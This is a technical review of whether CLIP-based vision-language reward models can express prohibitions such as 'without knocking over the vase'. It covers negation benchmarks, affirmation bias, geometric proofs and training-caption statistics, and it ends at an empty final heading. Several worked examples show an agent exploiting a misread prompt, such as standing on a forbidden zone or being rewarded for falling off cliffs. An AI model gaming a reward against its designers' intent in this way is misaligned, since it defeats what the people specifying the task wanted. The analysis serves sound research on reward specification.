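# Negation and prohibitions in prompts for vision-language reward models

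## How a sentence becomes a reward, and what a prohibition demands of it

A vision-language reward model turns a sentence into a training signal for a robot or another artificial agent. The model takes the sentence and a camera image of the agent's situation and returns a number for how well the two match. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise that number, so engineers don't have to write a scoring rule by hand for each task. Most published examples name something the agent should bring about, such as a kneeling posture. Everyday instructions often add a prohibition, which rules out some object, place or event, as in "go to the door without knocking over the vase". It is much less clear that a matching score can capture the prohibition.

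### Reinforcement learning and the matching score

The learning algorithm comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step the world is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward $R$. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Rewards add up over an episode to the return, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

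$$g=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and nothing outside the return influences the result. A designer who wants the vase to survive must either make $R$ depend on whether it does or impose a separate rule on the agent.

The usual source of the matching score is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector in a space that the two encoders share. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. Training takes a batch of $N$ such pairs and compares every image with every text. It raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ mismatches. (Cosine similarity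 is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles.) For image embeddings $v_i$ and text embeddings $w_i$ of length 1, the quantity that training minimises has this form in Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot w_i/\kappa}}{\sum_{j}e^{v_i\cdot w_j/\kappa}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot w_i/\kappa}}{\sum_{j}e^{v_j\cdot w_i/\kappa}}\right]$$

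Each fraction is the probability of picking the right partner out of the $N$ candidates in the batch, and the constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect that probability. Researchers call models of this type contrastive. Training requires a caption to fit its own picture better than it fits the other pictures in the batch, but never requires the model to judge whether a sentence is true of a picture.

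Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the similarity directly as a reward, with no further training of CLIP. If $w$ is the embedding of the prompt and $v_s$ the embedding of the camera image of state $s$, the reward is

$$R(s)=\frac{w\cdot v_s}{|w|\,|v_s|}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two. The prompt's embedding stays the same throughout training, so the program computes it once. Every frame then earns a score according to how closely its own embedding points in that one direction. Earlier frames do not enter the formula, and neither do the agent's actions. The policy commonly works from other inputs, such as joint angles and velocities, and the picture serves only to produce the reward.

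### What the early experiments asked for

Rocamonde and colleagues tested the formula mainly on a simulated humanoid robot, using eight tasks that they each specified in a single sentence. A trajectory counted as a success if a human rater judged the pose correct in at least half of the time steps. Kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits all reached a success rate of 100% over 100 trajectories. "Hands on hips" reached 64%, while "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" stayed at 0%. The results depended on how the simulation looked. The robot knelt successfully in 36% of trajectories with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the experimenters also moved the camera. It learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models.

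For 2023 this was good evidence that one sentence can specify a pose. It doesn't show whether prohibitions work, because all eight prompts describe a posture ("a humanoid robot kneeling") and none contains a "not". The experimenters did need prohibitions to say what they meant, but they used them only in the criteria for the human rater. A kneeling robot "must not be losing balance nor kneeling in the air", hands on hips must not be on the chest, and a robot on one leg must not have both feet on the floor.

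A variant from Google DeepMind comes a little closer to using an unwanted sentence. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) compare each image with the goal and with a set of other sentences, convert the similarities into probabilities, and give a reward of 1 only if the goal's probability passes a threshold. They call the other sentences "negatives", but these are other goals from the same list, such as finding or lifting a different object. An image that fits another goal better gets no reward, though no outcome is forbidden. When the task was to open apps on a phone, a description of the finished state ("Screenshot of [TASK] on Android") trained better agents than a command ("Open the [TASK] app"). Baumli and colleagues suspect that this reflects the captions CLIP learned from. If so, a prohibition is awkward to put in a prompt because it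 doesn't describe a finished state.

Koussios and colleagues still start from the cosine formula in 2026, but they call the rewards it produces noisy and unreliable, and they retrain a small part of the image encoder to make them more stable.

### Four things "must not" can mean

As an example, a household robot starts at one end of a hallway and has to reach the door at the other. A vase stands beside the direct path, red paint marks a zone on the floor, and a fixed camera supplies the frames. The owner could mean any of four things by adding a "must not", and they differ in how much a judge would need to know to decide whether the robot complied.

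The least demanding prohibition requires only that an object be absent from the picture. For example, there should be no broken china on the floor when the robot stands at the door. One frame is enough to check this if the camera has a clear view, but if the robot stops between the camera and the shards, the picture will also show no shards. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report similar trouble in *MVR* with robot limbs that hide one another from a single viewpoint, and they use video from four sides instead. If nothing is hidden, the reward formula has all the information it needs, so a wrong score for "no broken china" must come from how the encoders handle the sentence or the image.

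Checking that a robot never entered a forbidden region, such as a red zone, requires the whole history. A single frame shows only whether the robot is on red paint now, and a frame at the door looks the same whichever way the robot came. A per-frame score can still discourage the crossing if frames on red paint score lower, but the total penalty must outweigh the reward gained by reaching the door sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frame scores 0.30 when the robot is at the door and 0.20 anywhere else, and that an episode lasts 100 steps without discounting. The direct path takes 20 steps, five of them in the red zone, and the detour takes 30. The direct path earns 20 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.30 = 28 and the detour earns 30 × 0.20 + 70 × 0.30 = 27, so training will favour the direct path. Adding "without entering the red zone" to the prompt changes this only if the extra words lower the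 score of each frame in the zone by more than 0.20, which is twice the difference between being at the door and being elsewhere. Under affirmation bias, the model's tendency to treat "no red zone" much like "red zone", the extra words would raise the score in the zone.

A cap on total violations does not quite mean "never" either. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can break a rule at particular steps while its total stays under the cap.

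Written rules about places take more forms than the red zone example. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) collected 984 rules for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot from online workers. Some rules cap the number of visits to a dangerous square. Others set a minimum distance from an object, and a single frame is enough to check this at any given moment. A third group forbids a place only after an earlier event, for example "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass", so the network that reads the rules needed a memory of past states. The researchers also separate instructions, which tell the agent what to do, from constraints, which tell it only what not to do regardless of its goal, whereas a vision-language reward combines both in one sentence and scores them with one number.

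Knocking over the vase is an event that spans frames, with the vase upright in one and on its side in the next. A reward model needs at least those two frames to detect it, because a single image of a vase on its side doesn't show whether it just fell or was already lying there. Since a toppled vase tends to stay down, a designer can often penalise every frame that shows it on its side instead. This shortcut fails when the robot stands the vase up again, because the penalty then stops.

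The same difficulty arises with wanted behaviour that involves motion. Luo and colleagues describe how a humanoid that maximises the similarity of single images to "running" keeps returning to the pose that best matches the word instead of alternating its legs. *LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on simulated driving, notes that a still image may leave out speed and acceleration, which affect how likely a crash is. One version of its system therefore scores the latest 30 frames together.

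Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no adequate reward function if the reward may depend on the current step but not on the history. One of their examples resembles a prohibition. An agent has two actions in each of two states, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the forbidden one equally good too. A suitable reward does exist if the designer tolerates some difference in value among the three. What a reward can express also depends partly on what the state includes. For the red zone, a flag that records an earlier crossing would let a step-by-step reward punish it at any later time, but a camera frame contains no such flag.

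Finally, the owner may want to avoid damage that nobody thought to mention. If the prompt is only "go to the door", the owner would still be angry about a broken vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) begins with nearly the same case, in which an agent must get from A to B as quickly as possible and a vase is on the shortest route. Interpreting the prompt better cannot help much, because the prompt doesn't mention the vase. Rocamonde and colleagues concede that the reward will be wrong if the text leaves out too much of what the person intends, and that this risk grows with the complexity of the task.

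To identify damage that the prompt doesn't mention, a judge has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent hadn't acted, which even a complete recording of the run doesn't show. If a child eats the biscuits on the hall table while the robot rolls past, the hallway has changed, but the robot has done nothing wrong. Krakovna and colleagues use a similar example, a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, to show that penalizing any irreversible departure from the starting state gives an agent a reason to stop a person from eating. Some damage is also necessary for the task, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

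Computer scientists make a similar distinction when they specify programs. "Nothing bad ever happens" is a property of a single run, and a finite part of the run is enough to show a violation. A claim about the difference the robot made compares one run with another that never took place. "Knocking over" is partly a claim of this second kind because it implies that the robot caused the fall, so judging it strictly requires knowing whether a draught would have toppled the vase anyway.

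### The competing answers

The most pessimistic view is that a prompt cannot express a prohibition at all, because a contrastive model tends to reward whatever the sentence names. Others hold that the encoder can learn to interpret "not" if its training data contain enough suitable examples. Ye and colleagues avoid the word by describing the forbidden outcome affirmatively ("a collision is happening") and subtracting its score. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, use a constrained decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while violations are counted separately and must stay within a set limit on average. Krakovna and colleagues want an impact measure, which penalises changes to the world relative to some baseline and so needs no list of forbidden changes. Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations,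 and that hope now extends to models that process an image and a sentence together and answer in text.

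## Evidence that contrastive models score the objects named and pass over "not"

CLIP gives a photograph of a dog similar scores for a caption that mentions the dog and for the same caption with "not" added. In *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP accurately retrieves pictures of a class even when the prompt negates the class name. In *Negation Matters*, Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar used CLIP to search for "a dog not on a beach", and the top five results were all beach scenes. If a reward model treats its prompt the same way, adding "without knocking over the vase" either has no effect or makes matters worse.

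Singh and colleagues collected 228,246 images, each with a true caption and an altered caption that denies something visible, such as a city street "without billboards" when the billboards are there. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 66.4% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. That result may overstate how well CLIP handles negation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know "No" Better* that the negated caption is always wrong in this test, so a model could do well by scoring every negated caption lower. In their own test, either sentence can be right. CLIP had to decide whether a face showed each of 40 attributes, such as "wearing glasses" or "not wearing glasses", and was right 60.8% of the time, where guessing again gives 50%. The same CLIP sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with 73.4% accuracy, so poor object recognition probably doesn't explain the low score.

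### How NegBench tests negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,239 samples in 18 task variations that uses everyday photographs, short videos, chest X-rays and synthetic images.

Each retrieval item is a photograph's caption with an added true statement that some object is absent. The object is chosen because it often appears alongside the things in the picture. In half of the variations, a language model rewords the result. One caption describes pies on a table and a person beside a wall of pots and pans, and adds that there is no fork. The model under test has to find the right photograph in a large collection. The measure is recall@5, the share of captions whose own photograph is among the five with the highest scores.

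On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, OpenAI's CLIP drops from 54.8% with the original captions to 48.0% with the negated ones. Two CLIP models with different training data lose 7.6 and 7.7 points. These losses are modest, and longer, reworded sentences may account for part of them. The losses are larger on pairs of synthetic images that show the same scene with and without one object, such as an armadillo with and without a cactus beside it. NegCLIP, a version retrained to be more sensitive to word order and composition, loses 23.0 points on these pairs. ConCLIP, which Singh and colleagues retrained on negated captions, loses 18.0.

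In the multiple-choice questions, the model scores four sentences against one image, and only one of the sentences is true. A sentence can affirm an object ("This image includes A"), deny one ("This image does not include B"), or do both ("This image includes A but not B"). Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On VOC2007, a set of photographs labeled for 20 kinds of object, CLIP chooses correctly in 82% of questions where the true sentence is an affirmation, but in only 3% where it is a denial.

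The contrast between the two kinds of question is firmer evidence than the overall accuracy. Alhamoud and colleagues report that CLIP's accuracy on all the COCO questions is 39% in their main results but 16% in an appendix. Both figures are low for four-choice questions, and larger or newer contrastive models did no better. The models have trouble with actions as well as objects, which matters for a prohibition on knocking something over. One video question shows a clip whose correct description is that people are riding, not walking. CLIP answers 32.1% of the video questions correctly.

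### Why the score falls below guessing

Random guessing would be right eight times as often as CLIP was on the VOC2007 denials. Something must therefore push CLIP towards wrong answers, and one of the published items, a photograph with a motorbike and no person, shows what. The true sentence is that there is no person in the image. The three false ones are that there is a person but no motorbike, that there is a person, and that there is no motorbike.

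Without the negation words, the true sentence is reduced to "person", which matches nothing in the picture, and the sentence denying the motorbike is reduced to "motorbike", which is clearly there. A model that scores only the objects named will choose the false sentence because it mentions the motorbike.

Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias because "a dog" and "no dog" have nearly the same embedding. They found that most of the CLIP models choose denials too often, frequently ones that deny an object in the picture. A general preference for sentences with "no" can't explain this, since it would have raised accuracy on questions where a denial is true. The test's design also adds to the effect. In 67% of the questions no affirmative sentence is true, so the sentence that best matches the visible objects is often a false denial.

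They also wrote 24 sentences that affirm each object and 24 that deny it, and projected the sentence embeddings onto the directions in which they vary most. In CLIP the two groups overlap. A model trained only on text separates them clearly, so the sentences contain enough information to tell the groups apart.

The overlap matters for a reward because the sentence enters the formula only through its embedding. Take two prompts with embeddings $w$ and $w'$ and a frame with embedding $v$, all of length 1. Their rewards for that frame can differ by no more than the distance between the prompts:

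$$|w\cdot v-w'\cdot v|\le |w-w'|$$

If adding "no" didn't change the embedding at all, every frame would get the same reward as before in any environment, but similar embeddings don't guarantee similar behaviour. Two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are still 0.14 apart, and in the invented hallway numbers used earlier, a frame at the door and a frame elsewhere differed by only 0.10. A small shift could matter if it were in the right direction, and a projection onto a few directions might not show it. Testing this requires looking at how the score ranks images.

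### What the bias would do to a reward

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an embedding has two features, one for the door and one for the vase. The prompt is "go to the door without knocking over the vase". If the text encoder passes over "without knocking over" and weights the two nouns equally, the prompt becomes $w=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. A frame that shows the door with the vase in view has the same embedding, and a frame that shows only the door has $(1,0)$. The rewards are

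$$\frac{1\cdot1+1\cdot1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=1.00\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1\cdot1+1\cdot0}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

The robot is at the door in both frames, but it gets a higher reward in the frame with the vase. A prompt such as "a hallway with no vase" would fail in the same way, because pictures that contain a vase would score highest.

This is only part of the problem, because the vase's owner objects to a toppled vase but not to a standing one. If we add a third feature for things lying on their side, and the encoder treats "knocking over" as another description of what should be visible, the prompt becomes $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$. In this invented example, a frame of the door alone scores 0.58, one that also shows a standing vase scores 0.82, and one that shows the vase toppled, which the prompt prohibits, scores highest at 1.00.

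Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, give the general form. Let $\alpha>0$ be the amount of the forbidden thing in a frame and $\beta$ the weight of that thing in the prompt's embedding. If two frames differ only in the forbidden thing, everything else cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$s(\text{without})-s(\text{with})=-\alpha\beta$$

The frame without the forbidden thing scores higher only if $\beta$ is negative. If $\beta$ is zero, the frames score the same and the prohibition has no effect. Affirmation bias means that $\beta$ is positive, so the frame with the forbidden thing scores higher.

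The formula leaves out that real embeddings are scaled to length 1, so a vase in the picture weakens the match with the door. In the two-feature example, this offsets a small reward for the vase. With a weight of 1 on the door and $b$ on the vase, the frame with the vase scores higher only if $(1+b)/\sqrt2>1$, which means $b>0.41$. But a camera frame contains many other things. If the door is one of 20 equally strong features, adding the vase changes the total length little, and the threshold falls to about 0.025. A slight tendency to reward the word "vase" is then enough to favour frames that show one.

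Reinforcement learning would exploit such an error. In the earlier hallway example, suppose that adding "without entering the red zone" raises the score of frames on the red paint from 0.20 to 0.32, slightly above the 0.30 for a frame at the door. A robot that goes directly to the door earns 15 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.32 + 80 × 0.30 = 28.6. A robot that reaches the paint in seven steps and stays there earns 7 × 0.20 + 93 × 0.32 = 31.2. Training would therefore favour standing on the red paint, which the prompt was meant to prohibit.

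### From retrieval to frames

The tests so far cover retrieval and classification, and none of them trains an agent. A reward model's task is easier in some respects, because it only has to rank the frames the agent encounters.

The 3% result on VOC2007 transfers least directly to rewards, because the test compares four sentences for one image, while a reward compares many images for one sentence. If CLIP added 0.05 to the score of every sentence containing "no", many answers in a multiple-choice test could change. In training, it would add the same 0.05 to every frame, so the best policy would stay the same in episodes of fixed length.

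Tests that fix the sentence and vary the image are more informative. Park and colleagues used sentences with "no", "not" or "without" that people had written to pick out one object among similar ones. For each sentence, CLIP had to choose between two patches of the same image that showed the same type of object, only one of which fit the sentence. This resembles scoring images for a reward when the robot, room and camera stay the same. Four versions of CLIP chose correctly in 57% to 59% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The score therefore contains a little information about what the sentence excludes, but far too little to rely on.

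In Kim and colleagues' collections, every image contains the wanted object and some also contain the forbidden one, so detecting the wanted object doesn't help a model rank them. For "a car is present but no traffic light", the five images ranked highest by SigLIP2, a recent contrastive model, all contained a traffic light. Across 950 pairs of objects, nine unmodified models reached a mean average precision of 61 to 63, where 100 means that every valid image ranks above every invalid one. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because a random order scores roughly the percentage of images that are valid, which would be about 50 in an evenly split collection and higher where valid images outnumber the others.

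The most favourable results for CLIP come from Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. They object that recall on NegBench counts only one photograph as correct when several may fit the query. COCO, for example, has more than one photograph of a clean kitchen with nobody in it. They instead used a generative vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text, to judge CLIP's top result. That result fitted the scene in 46.7% of queries, and about five in six of those images also lacked the excluded object (39.4% of all queries).

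This weakens the claim that CLIP always retrieves images containing what the sentence excludes. It is weaker evidence about whether CLIP understands the exclusion, because an image can satisfy it by chance. Kim and colleagues note that in such large collections the excluded object rarely appears together with the wanted one. Most photographs of a kitchen, for example, would have no person in them even if the query didn't mention one. Sammani and colleagues removed this advantage by using 10 valid and 10 violating images for each of 10 unusual queries ("a giraffe but not outdoors"). CLIP's top image was valid for six queries. Random guessing would be right for five on average, and ten queries are too few to distinguish CLIP's result from guessing.

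These results are better evidence that the prohibition is lost than that it is reversed. If "not" had a weak and unreliable effect, accuracy with a fixed sentence would be slightly above chance, as it is here, whereas it would fall below 50% if the score reliably favoured the excluded thing. Reversal happens for particular sentences, as with the traffic lights and the beach, but it is unknown how often it happens for the prompts a robot's owner would write.

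Naming an object in the prompt may do less harm with an agent than with a photograph collection, or more. If a fixed camera shows the same hallway vase in every frame, naming the vase adds about the same amount to every score and may do no harm. If the robot can block the view or push the vase out of the picture, the vase's effect on the score starts to influence what the robot does. Training also searches for high scores, so it is more like retrieving the top five images than judging random pairs. An error that affects only a few kinds of frame can determine the outcome if the agent can produce those frames.

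A model could pass every retrieval test and still not change the robot's path, because these tests check only which image comes first, not the size of the margin. In the hallway example, frames in the red zone had to score more than 0.20 lower before the detour became the better route.

### What happens with agents

The closest measurement on a working reward model comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They fine-tuned CLIP to score an agent's behaviour in three games, Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid. Then they took recordings that matched their instructions and negated the instructions, changing "do" to "do not do" or "avoid", so that each recording showed what its new instruction prohibited. The similarity scores stayed high in all three games, although the fine-tuning had included similarly altered pairs as examples of bad matches.

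This evidence is closer to a reward setting than any from photograph collections, because it pairs game frames with instructions to act. If doing the forbidden thing scores high and unrelated behaviour scores low, training on the negated instruction should teach the agent to do what it forbids. Huang and colleagues did not test this, as they trained their agents only on the ordinary instructions.

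Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an agent on a vision-language reward with a negated prompt. The humanoid experiments by Rocamonde and colleagues used only affirmative prompts. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) teaches robots to follow instructions with exclusions, but it adapts a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into actions, and uses no vision-language reward. The claim that a negated prompt misleads an agent in training is therefore an inference from how the scores behave. That inference is well supported for loss of the prohibition, but weaker for reversal.

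One could run the missing experiment by training three agents in the same hallway, with the prompts "go to the door", "go to the door without knocking over the vase" and "go to the door and knock over the vase", and counting how often each one knocks over the vase. If affirmation bias carries over fully, the two agents whose prompts mention the vase should knock it over equally often.

Huang and colleagues measured how much rewarding the wrong behaviour harms an agent's performance. In Montezuma's Revenge, they replaced CLIP with simulated rewards computed from the game's internal state to control the errors exactly. An agent with only a bonus for exploring new situations reached the exit in every run. Adding accurate rewards for following the instructions helped it learn somewhat faster. When the added rewards also included small amounts for just being near a target, the success rate fell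 to 73.3%, and when they did not depend on the order of the instructions, it fell to 16.7%.

A reward model that misses a prohibition makes the same kind of mistake as in these errors, although they don't involve negation. It rewards a run that breaks the rule as if the run had followed it. Good results on recorded examples offer limited protection. One of the fine-tuned reward models for Crafter was right in 98% of the cases it accepted on test recordings, but Huang and colleagues warn that an agent trained with even such a model can perform badly, because training takes the agent into situations that the recordings don't cover. When they used CLIP-based rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, agents received reward even for falling off cliffs.

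## Whether the failure lies in the training data or in the geometry of the shared space

Contrastive models may ignore "not" because knowing its meaning was of little use for matching their training captions to images. Another possibility is that negation can't be represented in a format that allows only one vector per image, one vector per sentence and the angle between them. Better captions should help with the first problem, but retraining an encoder of this kind wouldn't fix the second. Two papers offer proofs that the geometry can't represent negation, while several others report higher scores on negation without changing the geometry.

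### A proof that puts every embedding on one line

Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, asks whether CLIP's scores could follow the rules of logic. Brody takes a collection of images and a list of basic descriptions, such as "a cat", and combines the descriptions into longer ones using "not", "and" and "or". Each basic description is true of some image and false of another. Under Brody's strict standard, an image must have cosine similarity 1 with every description that is true of it, and −1 with every basic description that is false of it.

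A photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog are enough to show why no model can meet this standard:

1. The cat photograph has similarity 1 with "a cat", so the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. The same goes for the dog photograph and "a dog".
2. "A cat or a dog" is true of both photographs, so its embedding must point the same way as each of them. Both photographs and all three sentences therefore lie on a single ray from the origin.
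3. The same argument links any two images, so every image lies on that ray, together with every description that is true of some image.
4. "A cat" is false of the dog photograph, so its similarity with that photograph must be −1. This puts "a cat" on the opposite ray.
5. The two rays have no point in common, so "a cat" cannot lie on both.

The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the exact values it requires. Three photographs that show only a cat, only a dog and only a car are enough to break the standard, without any "not" or "or". The vectors for "a dog" and "a car" would both have to point directly away from "a cat", which would make them identical, but they would also have to point away from each other. A model that met the standard couldn't sort pictures into even three categories, which CLIP does well. The proof therefore can't explain why CLIP handles "a dog" so much better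 than "no dog".

Brody describes the result as a limiting case and leaves open what happens if a true description only has to score at least $1-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. For any finite list of $D$ sentences, this weaker standard can be met. Give each image one coordinate per sentence, equal to $1/\sqrt D$ if the sentence is true of the image and $-1/\sqrt D$ if it is false, so that the vector has length 1. Give the $k$-th sentence a vector with 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere. The similarity between an image $v$ and that sentence is then

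$$v\cdot w_k=\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt D}$$

with a plus sign exactly when the sentence is true. Every sentence now ranks all the images that satisfy it above all the others, whether or not it contains a "not". Adding one more coordinate with the same large value to every vector, and rescaling, moves all the scores towards 1 without changing their order. With 512 sentences and an extra coordinate of 10, true descriptions score 0.9905 and false ones 0.9897, so a threshold of 0.99 separates them.

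This construction shows that cosine similarity doesn't rule out negation, though it doesn't show that a network could learn such an arrangement or extend it to new sentences. It uses a whole dimension for each sentence and leaves very small differences between true and false. A fixed number of dimensions may limit how many independent sentences a model can handle, but that is a different problem from representing negation.

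### A proof from the order of the scores

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, set a more realistic standard, which concerns only the order of the scores. They consider four abilities: describing basic content, binding a property to the right object, representing where things are, and negation. They write in the abstract that no space of CLIP's kind can combine any two of these. But each of their proofs assumes basic description and derives a conflict with one of the other three, so none rules out, say, a space that handles negation and spatial relations without basic description. This makes little difference for a reward, because a model that can't recognise basic content, such as a door, is useless anyway.

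Let $i(x)$ be the embedding of an image of $x$, $t(x)$ the embedding of the text "x", and $t(\neg x)$ that of "not x". Negation then requires, for different things $x$ and $y$:

$$t(x)\cdot t(\neg x)<t(y)\cdot t(\neg x)$$

$$i(x)\cdot t(\neg x)<i(x)\cdot t(y)$$

$$t(x)\cdot t(y)<t(\neg x)\cdot t(\neg y)$$

"Not a chair" must be the text least similar to "a chair" and the worst fit for a picture of a chair. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" must also be more alike than "a chair" and "a penguin", because most things are neither. Kang and colleagues call these conditions a relaxed version of negation. Under strict negation, "not a chair" should score close to 1 for every picture without a chair, because it is true of all of them.

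The proof, in the paper's supplement, spaces $M$ concepts evenly, so that any two have similarity $-1/(M-1)$ and all the vectors add up to zero. It then puts "not x" where its total similarity to images of everything else, minus its similarity to an image of $x$, is as large as possible:

$$t(\neg x)=\arg\max_{|u|=1}\,u\cdot\Big(\sum_{v\neq x}i(v)-i(x)\Big)=\arg\max_{|u|=1}\,u\cdot\big(-2\,i(x)\big)=-i(x)$$

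Since the text "x" and the image of $x$ share a position in this idealised space, "not x" is the exact opposite of "x". The two minus signs then cancel:

$$t(\neg x)\cdot t(\neg y)=\big(-t(x)\big)\cdot\big(-t(y)\big)=t(x)\cdot t(y)$$

The third condition requires the left side to be larger than the right, so it fails.

What fails here is one particular placement of "not x", the one that maximises a particular sum. The conditions are inequalities, and other placements satisfy all of them. Suppose that each concept has its own axis $e_x$ and that all of them share one extra axis $n$, with

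$$i(x)=\frac{e_x+\tfrac12 n}{\sqrt{1.25}},\qquad t(x)=e_x,\qquad t(\neg x)=\frac{n-e_x}{\sqrt2}$$

"Not a chair" now has similarity −0.71 with "a chair" and 0 with "a penguin". A picture of a chair scores 0.89 with "a chair", 0 with "a penguin" and −0.32 with "not a chair". "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" have similarity 0.5, compared with 0 for "a chair" and "a penguin". All three conditions hold, and each picture still matches its own description best. Adding small shifts for an object's colour or position wouldn't change this. A single space can therefore meet the requirements for both basic description and negation, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

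Placing "no vase" at the exact opposite of "vase" breaks only a condition that compares two sentences with each other. The placement would still work for a reward, which compares one sentence with many images. Frames that show a vase would score lower than frames that don't, which is all this prohibition requires.

The argument about binding is more worrying for a robot's owner. Kang and colleagues derive that the embedding of a scene with two objects is the normalised sum of its parts, so a red cube with a blue ball has the same embedding as a blue cube with a red ball. In the hallway, a toppled vase beside an upright lamp would have the same embedding as an upright vase beside a toppled lamp, and no prompt could give those two frames different rewards. This derivation also picks the optimum of a sum, so it describes only encoders that add up parts. CLIP seems to behave somewhat like that.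 On a test of which colour belongs to which object, two versions were right 20% and 22% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time.

### What a single fixed prompt requires

Both proofs concern a space in which all sentences get the right scores at once, but a reward uses one or two prompts that stay the same throughout training. With a single prompt, sentences can't conflict, so it's enough to have a direction $w$ along which frames that break the prohibition score lower than frames that respect it. Such a direction exists only if a flat boundary can separate the image encoder's embeddings of the two kinds of frame.

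The lengths of the vectors don't prevent this either. Let the first coordinate stand for the door and the second for the red zone, both equally strong in the images, and let the prompt be

$$w=\frac{(1,-b)}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

In the earlier hallway example, the detour became the better route only if a frame in the red zone lost more than twice what a frame at the door gained, which means $b>2$. At $b=2$ the weight on the door has fallen from 1 to 0.45, but both weights shrink by the same factor, so the best route doesn't change. The geometry therefore allows a prompt to carry a prohibition strong enough to change the robot's path.

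Getting an encoder to produce that prompt is harder. The methods described below train for the correct order of scores, and any positive $b$ correctly orders two frames that differ only in the red paint. An encoder that mapped "without entering the red zone" to $b=0.5$ would rank such pairs perfectly, but the robot would still drive across the paint.

### Replacing the single vector with a map

Kang and colleagues conclude that retraining cannot repair a model that reduces each image and each sentence to one vector. They leave CLIP's encoders unchanged but use more of their output. CLIP cuts a sentence into tokens (words or parts of words) and an image into patches, computes a vector for each, and normally keeps only one summary vector for the sentence and one for the image. Kang and colleagues instead calculate the cosine similarity of every token with every patch, which gives a 30 by 197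 grid of numbers they call a dense cosine similarity map. A small network with two convolutional layers turns this map into a score. Words such as "not" and "above" don't correspond to any patch, so the method gives each one a fixed row of random numbers that the network can learn to recognise.

With about 20,000 training samples, the maps raised accuracy on a four-choice test of spatial relations from 30.5% to 63.7%. The gains on NegBench's multiple-choice questions were smaller, from 41.5% to 48.6% for COCO and from 37.9% to 49.0% for VOC2007. A version trained on synthetic images scored slightly below CLIP on both. Although Kang and colleagues locate the problem in the geometry, they attribute the weaker results on negation to their training data, because the training captions follow templates while the test questions use natural language.

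Alhamoud and colleagues raised CLIP's score on the COCO questions to 54.4% by retraining alone, still representing each image and each caption as a single vector. The comparison isn't fair, because the retraining used millions of images and a different version of CLIP. But the result shows that scores on negation haven't yet reached a limit that only a different geometry could raise.

### How training captions use "not"

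OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training set, so Park and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a public collection on which others have trained similar models. They found negation words in 2.91 million of its 414 million captions, or 0.70%. The shares in two larger collections were 0.75% and 0.93%. People who caption a photograph usually describe what it shows and have little reason to list what is missing.

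Some of these captions contain a negation that has nothing to do with the picture. One photograph of ribs comes with the text "You will NOT fail with this technique". Another caption reads "How to change a car battery WITHOUT losing settings". Park and colleagues give four such examples but don't estimate how common they are. Like "go to the door without knocking over the vase", the battery caption names an action and excludes an event, but a photograph of a car battery can't show whether any settings were lost.

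Rarity alone probably doesn't explain the failure. The 2.91 million captions are more than twelve times as many as the 229,000 that Park and colleagues later used to retrain CLIP with some success. Park and colleagues' captions differ mainly in that the negation matches the image. The training objective matters too. Sammani and colleagues point out that a batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". A model can therefore match nearly every image to its caption from the nouns alone, and ignoring "not" barely increases its training loss.

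### What retraining changes

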